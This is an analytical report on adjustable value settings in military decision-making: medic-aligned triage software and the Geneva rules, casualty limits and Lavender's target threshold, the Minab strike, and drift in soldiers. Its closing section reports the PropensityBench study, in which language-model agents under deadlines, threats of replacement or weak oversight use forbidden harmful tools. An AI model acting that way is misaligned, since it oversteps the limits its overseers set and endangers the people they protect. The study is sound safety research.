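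Additional Protocol I (1977), which covers international armed conflicts, extends this protection to wounded civilians. Its Article 10 requires care "to the fullest extent practicable" and allows only medical grounds for distinguishing among the wounded. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention binds it, and the ICRC lists the rule in Article 10 of the protocol as customary law.

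Medical grounds include the chance of saving a patient as well as the severity of the wound. Medics can treat the worst injured first when there are enough of them, but when casualties overwhelm them, they may start with the patients whom quick, simple treatment is most likely to save. A medic who prioritizes saving the most people and one who goes straight to the most critical patient can therefore both be acting lawfully. This leaves lawful choices for an alignable decision-maker to make, and the law prohibits only a handful of its possible settings.

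In 2022, soon after DARPA announced the programme, Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, asked in The Washington Post whether civilians hurt in a large explosion would get lower priority even if they were badly wounded. He called this a value judgement that people can tell a machine to make in a certain way but that the machine will not work out for itself. He added that military leaders would have to decide how much responsibility to give the algorithm. In the same article, Sally Applin, who studies how people and algorithms interact, worried about the precedent of leaving a decision over someone's life to a machine. Her worry has no simple legal answer, but Asaro's question does. Under Article 10, a badly wounded civilian goes before a lightly wounded soldier, and a low-fairness setting could reverse that order.

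### Affiliation and merit as reasons for priority

Affiliation focus violates the rule whenever it puts a comrade ahead of someone in more urgent need. Its defenders can reply that it need only decide between patients whose needs are equally urgent. Gross describes a case from Iraq in which an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier both have gunshot wounds to the chest and low blood oxygen. The medics have one chest tube tray and enough local anaesthetic for one patient. They will use a needle to release the trapped air in the other patient's chest, and a flight medic will monitor him. Participants in an American workshop said without hesitation that the American should get the tube "because he's our brother".

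Gross thinks this is permissible. A coin toss would be impartial, but in Gross's view it would ignore the obligations that members of a small unit, like members of a family, have to one another. Those obligations should count only when no impartial criterion separates the patients. Soldiers also fight better when they trust their comrades to look after them, which is a practical argument for allowing it.

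The moral case is strong, but the legal case is doubtful. When two patients have equal needs, a medic has to treat one of them first, so Article 12 can hardly forbid every way of choosing. Tossing a coin or starting with the nearest patient makes none of the distinctions the article lists. Choosing the American over the Iraqi looks much more like a distinction based on nationality. A medic who prefers their own platoon to another platoon of the same army avoids that objection but still conflicts with the wording of Article 10, which excludes all non-medical grounds.

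A tie-breaker is also hard to confine to ties. Gross notes that a field medic without diagnostic equipment may not be able to tell which of two soldiers is more badly hurt, and may treat a moderate difference as no difference. Software would face the same problem. Two estimates of severity will almost never be identical, so a programmer must decide how close they have to be to count as equal. That tolerance is a further setting, and widening it makes the software decide more cases by affiliation.

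Gross argues that loyalty may sometimes prevail even when the choice is not a tie, such as between one comrade's life and the lives of two or more strangers, or between a comrade's limb and a stranger's life. Even then, medics must stabilise or sedate a gravely wounded enemy while they attend to a comrade. If the comrade's wound is slight and the enemy's life is in danger, the enemy should get the treatment once the comrade is stable.

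Merit focus is harder to defend under the law. Fault is not a medical reason for priority, and the Geneva Conventions protect the wounded regardless of what they did before they were wounded. Merit can also be a proxy for nationality. A medic may well blame the enemy for the battle, and a machine set to that medic's values could then rank every prisoner last without using affiliation.

The order of treatment alone may not reveal a machine's reasons, as one of Chen and colleagues' test cases shows. After a bombing at a festival, a paramedic can save either a young woman with severe fractures or the suspected bomber, who has stopped breathing but would recover quickly with help. The model's target disposition was high utilitarianism. Under ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it chose the bomber partly because he might give information to the police. Under the new method, it made the same choice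 based on medical condition and chance of survival, which together scored 1.62 for the bomber and 0.625 for the woman. The attack is a civilian one, but on a battlefield only the second set of reasons would satisfy Article 12. An inspector would need to read the model's reasoning as well as its choices, and even then the stated reasoning might not be the real reasoning.

### Treating the lightly wounded first

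The word "useful" in the low-fairness instruction relates to an older dispute over whether medics may treat the lightly wounded first so that those soldiers can return to the fighting. In the standard example, from 1942, military doctors had very little penicillin and gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who would soon be fit for duty, ahead of soldiers with serious battle wounds who would never fight again.

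Gross defends the practice on the grounds that an army needs fit soldiers to win, and that defeat would be worse for everyone it protects than the deaths of some patients whom doctors could have saved. By the same reasoning, wounded enemies are treated last. Gross accepts that this conflicts on its face with the Geneva Conventions, but argues that military necessity can sometimes justify breaking them. The journal's summary of *Caring for Compatriots* describes the approach as problematic under international law.

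The penicillin case is weaker support than it seems because it predates the 1949 text. The Convention then in force prohibited only distinctions of nationality, which did not arise among soldiers of the same army. Today only an "urgent medical reason" could justify the same decision, and a commander's need for riflemen is not one. Gross also reports that the choice between saving the severely wounded and returning the moderately wounded to duty was relatively rare in Iraq and Afghanistan.

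Even someone who agrees with Gross has reason to keep this choice out of a machine's settings. The doctors of 1942 were rationing one scarce drug in a particular emergency. A setting that favours useful patients would stay in force after the shortage ended, until somebody changed it. If necessity can ever justify departing from Article 12, a named commander with legal advice should have to make that case each time.

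### A worked example

A small change of setting can produce an unlawful decision. In a hypothetical case, a medic must decide whether to treat a badly hurt prisoner or a lightly hurt comrade first, and the software scores each option on affiliation and merit. Treating the prisoner first scores (0.1, 0.2), and treating the comrade first scores (0.9, 0.6). The software picks the option nearest to the user's target, so changing the target can switch its choice from the prisoner to the comrade.

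Call the affiliation target $a$ and set the merit target at 0.3. The squared distances are

$$d^2_{\text{prisoner}}=(a-0.1)^2+(0.2-0.3)^2,\qquad d^2_{\text{comrade}}=(a-0.9)^2+(0.6-0.3)^2.$$

The prisoner and the comrade are at equal distances when $a=0.55$. At 0.50 the prisoner is nearer, at 0.41 against 0.50 for the comrade, and at 0.60 the comrade is nearer, at 0.42 against 0.51. The order of treatment reverses between those two values even though nothing about the patients has changed, and the user may not know this.

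A cap on affiliation would not reliably prevent this. For a merit target $m$, the comrade goes first whenever

$$a>0.7-0.5m.$$

With affiliation capped at 0.5, a user who raises merit above 0.4 still gets the unlawful result. The cap would have to be below 0.2 to prevent that result at every merit target, and a different pair of patients would need a different cap.

The designer could instead add medical need as a third attribute. Suppose that treating the prisoner scores 0.9 on need, treating the comrade scores 0.1, and the target for need stays at 1.0. With merit at 0.3, the comrade would go first only if affiliation passed 1.05, which is off the scale. But with merit at 0.6, the comrade goes first once affiliation passes 0.9. Need counts heavily, but merit and affiliation together can still outweigh it.

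Article 12 doesn't allow that kind of trade. A closer translation of the rule removes the unlawful option before any scoring takes place. Let $L$ be the set of options that leave nobody waiting who has a clearly more urgent medical need than the patient treated first. The program then chooses

$$r^*=\arg\min_{r\in L} d(r).$$

Treating the lightly hurt comrade first is not in $L$, so only one option remains and the prisoner goes first at every possible target.

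| Target (affiliation, merit) | Two attributes | Need added as a third attribute | Unlawful option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | Prisoner | Prisoner | Prisoner |
| (0.6, 0.3) | Comrade | Prisoner | Prisoner |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Comrade | Prisoner | Prisoner |
| (1.0, 0.6) | Comrade | Comrade | Prisoner |

A filter for unlawful choices would be easy to add to Ravichandran and colleagues' software. Each decision-maker in it is a function that receives the scenario, a list of choices and an optional target. A separate program could remove the unlawful choices from the list before the function runs. The user could still adjust how the function chooses among the rest.

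The filter depends on an accurate medical assessment. If the prisoner's wounds are rated as slight, both options stay on the list and the affiliation target again determines the choice. Having the same language model make this assessment would be risky. When three annotators checked 80 of Chen and colleagues' cases step by step, they found the most errors in the step that scores the facts and filters them against the constraints, where the model assigned wrong values and discarded too much information.

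Nationality can also affect triage through the medical assessment. Gross describes how American field hospitals in Iraq and Afghanistan did not give local soldiers the same reconstructive surgery as Americans, because local hospitals lacked the artificial limbs and follow-up care to make it worthwhile. Prisoners, who were entitled to the same treatment as coalition troops, received better care than these allies. A program that ranked patients by how much they would gain from treatment could learn this pattern and rank local soldiers lower on grounds that look medical. Ranking patients by urgency rather than likely recovery would avoid much of this problem, although medics short of supplies often have to consider both.

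## Casualty limits and target thresholds in the Iraq, Gaza and Iran wars

Triage software with adjustable values is still being researched, but air forces have used adjustable limits for more than twenty years. Commanders have set how many civilian deaths a strike may risk and, more recently, the score at which software marks a person as a militant. The wars in Iraq and Gaza show how people treated those numbers when they wanted more strikes. The Iran war differs because its worst known error came from bad data, and nobody has shown that a limit had changed.

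### The American casualty limit

The US military's limit on predicted civilian deaths was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. According to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2017), planners watched the area around a target and estimated how many people were inside the blast radius. Each command had its own limit, which varied by region for political reasons. The limit applied to each strike separately, so a limit of five would have allowed ten strikes that were each expected to kill five civilians.

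Senior commanders set the casualty limit, with guidance from the president and the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that officers had no clear-cut method for choosing the limit and often relied on their own judgement. Approval to exceed it could come from the head of the air operations centre, the commander for the whole region, the defence secretary or the president.

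Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the casualty limit grew out of an incident on the first day of the Afghan war in October 2001, when an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. The general in charge wanted to fire, but a Centcom lawyer in Florida stopped him because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, Centcom held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six who saw four bystanders on the screen could tell the lawyers to stand down.

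This is one participant's memory, and Gersten plainly sides with the commanders. But if it is accurate, the casualty limit began partly as a way to get strikes approved. Any such limit also, in effect, permits the strikes that fall below it.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the threshold was an estimated 30 deaths. Human Rights Watch writes that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly had to personally authorise any strike with a higher estimate. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the air commander said in a briefing that July that there had been more than 50 such requests and Rumsfeld had approved them all. That outlet is openly partisan, but a 2009 Senate question reprinted by Common Dreams (2009) also states that Rumsfeld approved more than 50 strikes, although it gives the threshold as 50 deaths. The threshold of 30 has better support.

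Against Islamic State, the casualty limit depended on the target. Gersten said it was typically zero for a low-level commander, whereas it had been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Defense Daily reports that the limit stayed at zero for most targets until the end of 2016. In April 2016, officials told Military Times that some areas had a limit of ten, and that these areas shifted with the time, the place and the value of the target. Both accounts can be true if the higher limit applied to only a few targets.

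Approval to exceed the limit was not hard to get. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Centcom, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Together with Rumsfeld's record, this suggests that requiring senior approval did little to protect civilians once someone had asked for it. The limit may still have prevented strikes that nobody thought were worth a late-night call to Centcom, but those strikes would not appear in any record.

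People who worked on these strikes disagree about whether the casualty limit was useful. Chris Woods, who ran the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm falls when commanders hear from the top that the limit is one or five. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and backfired because it prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both claims could be true, since a low limit could reduce deaths from air strikes and still prolong a campaign. Neither man offered figures to show which effect was larger.

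The casualty estimates were a more basic weakness. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, said that planners used historical census figures for Iraq and that, without investigations on the ground, nobody compared predicted deaths with actual ones. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know they were there. No casualty limit could have stopped the strike, because limits apply only to the deaths planners expect.

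The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found it "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought its removal also took away something that forced commanders to discuss how many deaths were acceptable. Garlasco regretted the removal less and had more faith in the replacement, staff who study civilian life around targets, track casualties and use the lessons in training.

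### Israel's casualty limits in Gaza

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with the Hamas attack still under way, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The order is the central finding of *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. Sometimes they could risk five, and only rarely ten or more.

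The order also widened the list of targets. Officers could now strike ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours. Previously, they would usually have waited until a militant was alone outside.

A second order, issued the next day, capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day in total. Officials described the cap as a precaution, although it can also be read as a quota. The leadership removed it two days later. From November 2023 the army tightened some rules and halved the civilian limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, but that limit was still well above the usual pre-war level.

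The Israeli military does not deny that it changed the rules. In the statement quoted by The Forward, it said it had consistently used lawful means and methods and pointed out that Hamas places itself among civilians. Proportionality depends on the value of each target, so 20 deaths are much harder to justify for a junior fighter than for a brigade commander.

| Campaign and target | Reported limit per strike | Reported by |
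|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30, then the defence secretary | Human Rights Watch, Defense Daily |
| Islamic State, most targets to late 2016 | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Islamic State, some areas in 2016 | Up to 10 | Military Times |
| Gaza, before 7 October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Gaza, junior militants, October 2023 | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| Gaza, a few senior commanders | More than 100 | Kingsley |

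### How Lavender's threshold moved

The army permitted 20 deaths for each junior militant, so it mattered a great deal whom it counted as one. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on six Israeli intelligence officers to describe how software of the same name helped decide this. The army supplied data on known militants, and the software scored everyone else on the features those militants had in common. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, written under a pen name, describes a very similar machine. The book's examples of features that suggest someone is a militant include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

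One of Abraham's sources said the number of targets changed constantly because it depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The list peaked at about 37,000 people. When the definition was broad, the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that on days when too few people met the threshold, the army attacked at a lower one, while superiors shouted for more targets.

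Before relying on the list, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, the list included some 3,700 people with no such link. Lowering the threshold would probably reduce the rate, because it adds people who look less like known militants. If 90 of the 100 people above the original threshold are militants, and a lower threshold adds 50 people of whom only 25 are militants, accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 77 per cent even though the software has not changed. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, and the army would have needed a new sample each time it changed the threshold.

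Human checking could have caught some of these errors. According to Abraham, the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence. One officer quoted in the investigation said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man (Longreads, 2024).

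Abraham gives casualty limits close to Kingsley's, with 15 or 20 civilians allowed for a junior militant in the first weeks and, on several occasions, more than 100 for the commander of a battalion or brigade. The sources for both investigations are mostly anonymous, but two teams of reporters reached nearly the same numbers, and the army has acknowledged that the rules changed. The claim that Lavender's threshold was lowered has much weaker support because it comes only from Abraham's sources. The army denies using an AI system to identify militants and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

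If Abraham's account is right, the software only ranked people by their resemblance to examples that humans had chosen. Humans also set the cut-off score, accepted an error rate of about one in ten, cut the check to seconds, and set the number of bystanders who could die with each target. None of those choices was technically difficult, and they could have made each one differently with the same software.

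The two settings also combine, because the limit on each strike is multiplied by the number of targets. A limit of 20 for each of 37,000 targets would, on paper, permit strikes expected to kill 740,000 civilians, around a third of Gaza's population. Nobody has reported that Israel planned for anything like this, and many targets never came under attack. The calculation shows only that a limit on each strike does not effectively limit the deaths in a campaign when someone else can lengthen the target list. The daily cap of 500 would have limited the total, though at a very high level.

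Casualty estimates can only be tested against actual deaths. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) found that the military used flawed methods to assess the risk to civilians and routinely failed to review the harm after strikes. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note on the same investigation, reports that its researchers documented 136 strikes in October 2023 alone that each killed at least 15 people. This count can't separate the effect of the looser limit from that of the number of bombs dropped, but it shows that strikes with tolls near the new limit were common.

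### Practical drift and orders from above

Scott Snook, an organisational scholar and former US Army officer, introduced the term "practical drift" in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book is about an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. Written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had long been entering earlier. They also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The crew of the radar plane overseeing the zone had got used to paying helicopters little attention.

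Each of these habits made sense to the people who had it and normally did no harm. On 14 April the fighter pilots relied on the written rule, expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them, and took the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. Snook uses the term "practical drift" for this slow separation between what units do and their written procedures. It can happen without orders or bad intentions, and it can go unnoticed until two units with different habits have to depend on each other.

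The Israeli order of 7 October fits neither practical drift nor setting drift. The leadership rewrote the procedure itself within hours, so an officer who then risked killing 20 civilians was following it. An inspector checking for practical drift would compare conduct with the current orders and find that they matched. The inspector would have to compare the new order with the old one to see the change, and with the law to judge it. The change was also too sudden to count as setting drift. If the strikes it allowed were disproportionate, the order was misuse, but the army and its critics disagree about whether they were.

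The American limits against Islamic State moved in smaller steps, each approved by a senior officer, so setting drift describes them well. Snook's idea applies to the approvals. On paper, Austin could approve or refuse a request when called, but by Gersten's account the call had become a formality. Someone reading the written procedure would have overestimated how much it restrained anyone.

Lavender's threshold is harder to classify. According to Abraham, superiors pressed for targets, and officers lower down used whatever cut-off would supply them. The 20-second checks look like the habits Snook describes, except that the army had already said thorough checks were unnecessary. Superiors who demand results but leave the method open can produce this mixture of official direction and informal habit, in which a unit adopts a threshold without anyone having to sign an order for it.

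### Fewer people checking American strikes

Snook's pattern does appear in the programme meant to serve the same purpose as the cut-off value. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. It placed specialists in the regional commands to map civilian life around targets, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. The DoD Inspector General (2026) judged that seven of the objectives were mostly complete by February 2025, despite slow hiring and weak oversight.

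That month, two senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. As of April 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision. Even so, the steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for a new casualty database, and one command had largely disbanded its team by March 2025. The written policy stayed in force, and federal law requires the department to have such a policy and follow it. The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying.

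Here practice changed although nobody had rewritten the procedure. Unlike the helicopter crews in 1994, though, the commands were responding to clear signals from Washington, including a budget that cut the posts, and they did not want the change. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which carries reporting by ProPublica, describes a poll in which Hegseth offered the top commanders three sizes of cut. Nine chose the smallest and two rejected all three. Centcom argued for keeping its full team and warned that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification".

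By the start of the Iran war, a programme of just under 200 people had shrunk to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Centcom had one specialist left, though accounts differ on whether it had started with 16 or ten.

At a congressional hearing, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the department remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the committee, told him the Pentagon was breaking the law.

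*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian protection work while cutting the staff who did it. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Software can read more reports than one specialist, but whether it protects anyone depends on whether someone has set it up to question targets.

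The cuts may not last. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size, and the commanders supported it. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reported that Hegseth had not yet signed a partial restoration.

Hegseth also loosened the rules on who may approve a strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that a February 2025 directive relaxed oversight of strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders could target. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that senior officers could now attack members of designated terrorist groups without asking the White House. Supporters of the change complained that approvals had taken so long that targets got away. This was an authorised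 change of setting, like those made against Islamic State, but it concerned counter-terrorism and is weak evidence of the rules for a war with Iran.

Hegseth has mostly offered slogans about the Iran war. On 2 March 2026 he told reporters that American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*. Human Rights Watch (2026) found the remarks concerning because Hegseth had already weakened the offices that are meant to keep operations within the law. The remarks show his attitude but don't reveal what the orders said, or whether any number in them had changed.

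### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke anonymously for a Bloomberg investigation. The Los Angeles Times also ran the investigation, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

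The error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed the school as a military site. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and satellite images from 2018 show a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database that targeting staff used.

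Before the war, Centcom staff entered the site into Palantir's Maven system under its old label. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff assemble and rank targets. It also contained Anthropic's Claude model, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours staff had once needed, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

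The false label came from a database that people maintained, and the known accounts do not describe what Claude contributed to this target, if anything, so this evidence does not show that AI chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point and cites Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, who said humans kept final authority over what to strike. Former military officials have blamed humans and their outdated data.

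That verdict is mostly right, but it slightly understates the software's role. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, and it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If so, Maven worked as specified, but some of its users believed it had a safeguard that nobody had built. Maven's speed also mattered, because reducing hours of preparation to minutes leaves less time for somebody to look at a recent photograph, although the demand for 1,000 targets in a day came from the administration.

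No published evidence shows that a lowered setting led to the Minab strike, although Hegseth's remarks and the cuts might suggest it. The Pentagon had stopped using the cut-off value eight years earlier, and no report describes anyone changing a casualty limit or target score to allow the strike. A strict limit probably would not have stopped it either. Planners who believe a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility will expect few civilian deaths there, so the strike could have passed even a very low limit, much as the Mosul strike did in 2017.

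The case that the staffing cuts were a cause is stronger, but unproven. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory, and the officials attributed the lack of one to both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of the planning. A specialist mapping the neighbourhood might have noticed the school, which had its own website, but the officials were not sure that a review would have been enough.

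A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until after the November midterm elections, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

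Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. Some Centcom staff had assumed Maven was doing this before the war. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

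## Changes in conduct that nobody chose, in soldiers and in models

Behaviour drift is a change in conduct that nobody chose. For example, a casualty limit can stay at ten while soldiers apply it differently because they have grown angrier or because a supplier has replaced the model that advises them. Evidence of drift comes from surveys of soldiers at war and from laboratory tests of language models. Drift in soldiers also matters for machines, because an alignable decision-maker copies people. If war changes how a medic decides, a machine set to that medic's profile will reproduce how the medic decided when answering the profile questions.

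### What American troops reported in Iraq

Between late August and early October 2006, a US Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq and held focus groups. The commanding general in Iraq had requested the study, mainly to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them (Department of Defense, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings*, 2008). It was also the first survey in the series to examine ethical behaviour (Harben, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, 2007). Officials said they had picked the units with the most combat (Jelinek, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, 2007), so the results do not describe the whole force.

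Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and that 17 per cent of each would treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

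About one in ten of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or a positive screening for a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". That is hard to reconcile with the mistreatment troops reported in the survey.

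The published figures differ slightly. Jelinek wrote that a little more than half of soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) later put the share at 44 per cent. It also reported that 13 per cent of soldiers damaged property needlessly, which alone exceeds the Army's figure of one in ten. These differences of a few points in self-reported conduct do not change the general picture.

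Warner and colleagues then studied one infantry brigade before and after ethics training. The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed their subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed how to behave in similar situations. The team surveyed 397 soldiers about three months into the deployment and a separate random sample of 421 about three months after the training.

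| Soldiers who said they... | All units, 2006 | All units, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| damaged property needlessly | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreatment | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |

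The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large to be. The second group had also seen more combat, which makes the improvement more impressive. But soldiers who had just heard what their leaders expected may have been less willing to admit misconduct, even anonymously. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change this explains.

Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. After adjustment for age, rank, mental health and other factors, each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences multiplied the odds by 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, which roughly doubles the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder was not associated with mistreatment once the team accounted for combat, though before that adjustment soldiers with the disorder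 had about four times the odds.

Only 28 soldiers in the second sample reported damaging property or hitting someone, so these estimates are rough. The surveys also compared different soldiers rather than following the same ones through the war. Soldiers who see more combat also meet more civilians and so have more opportunities to mistreat them, and they may have differed from the others before they arrived. Still, an analysis of the whole 2007 survey found more misconduct, and less willingness to report it, among soldiers who had been in Iraq longer, as one would expect if people change during a deployment.

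### Which version of a medic to copy

None of these soldiers was choosing between patients, so the surveys cannot show that triage attributes shift in combat, but they do make it risky to assume that those attributes stay the same. SoarTech's profiles are based on the assumption that traits are stable, but a medic might give different answers at a quiet base in Virginia than eight months into a bad deployment.

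DARPA's researchers used a virtual-reality exercise to check answers given at a desk, but the exercise cannot reproduce months of fighting or the death of a friend. A better test would profile the same medics before and during a deployment, then compare any change with the ordinary variation between two tests taken a week apart.

Excluding medics with mental-health problems from the group that a machine copies would not be enough. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, heavy combat predicted mistreatment even after they accounted for post-traumatic stress and depression. The most experienced combat medics are the obvious people to copy, but they will often have had the most exposure to combat.

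It may be best to set a machine to the medic's calm, peacetime profile. It would not get angry after an ambush, and it could hold the medic to standards they would endorse on a better day, which is a real advantage over an exhausted human. However, matching machines to their users creates pressure to give up that advantage. Suppose a medic's affiliation focus was 0.3 before deployment and is 0.6 after losing several comrades. A machine still set to 0.3 now gets an alignment score of only 0.7, and the medic may trust it less. The natural remedy is to measure the medic again and update the target, which would look like routine maintenance but would turn the medic's drift into setting drift. In the earlier example of a badly hurt prisoner and a lightly hurt comrade, with the merit target at 0.3, the updated machine would put the comrade first.

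### Language models under deadlines and targets

A language model's conduct can also change with the messages it receives. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain power. In each scenario, a model working as an agent has a task and two software tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do.

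The safe tool always fails. The model receives an error message and is told that the fault lies in the underlying system. It then receives up to twelve more messages, each applying more pressure than the last and coming from someone equally or more senior. Depending on the run, the pressure comes from a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, a threat to replace the model, a promise of more power, or weak oversight. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

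| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name for the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The comparison overstates the effect of pressure. A run without pressure lasts one round, whereas a run with pressure can last thirteen, so the model has many more opportunities to break the rule. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7 per cent chance of doing so in each round, independent of the others, it would break the rule in

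$$1-(1-0.047)^{13}\approx 0.465$$

of the scenarios, or 46.5 per cent. Its actual score was 46.1 per cent. The same sum gives 38.7 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual score, so repetition alone is a poor explanation for that model. Real rounds are not independent, and the sum is only a rough check. A fairer control would send the same number of neutral reminders.

The effect of the tool's name does not have this problem, because both versions had the same number of rounds. The warnings were also the same, but OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8 per cent of scenarios when its name sounded dangerous and in 59.3 per cent when it sounded harmless. Military software often gives violent acts bland names, so a model that relies on the name could miss what an action does.

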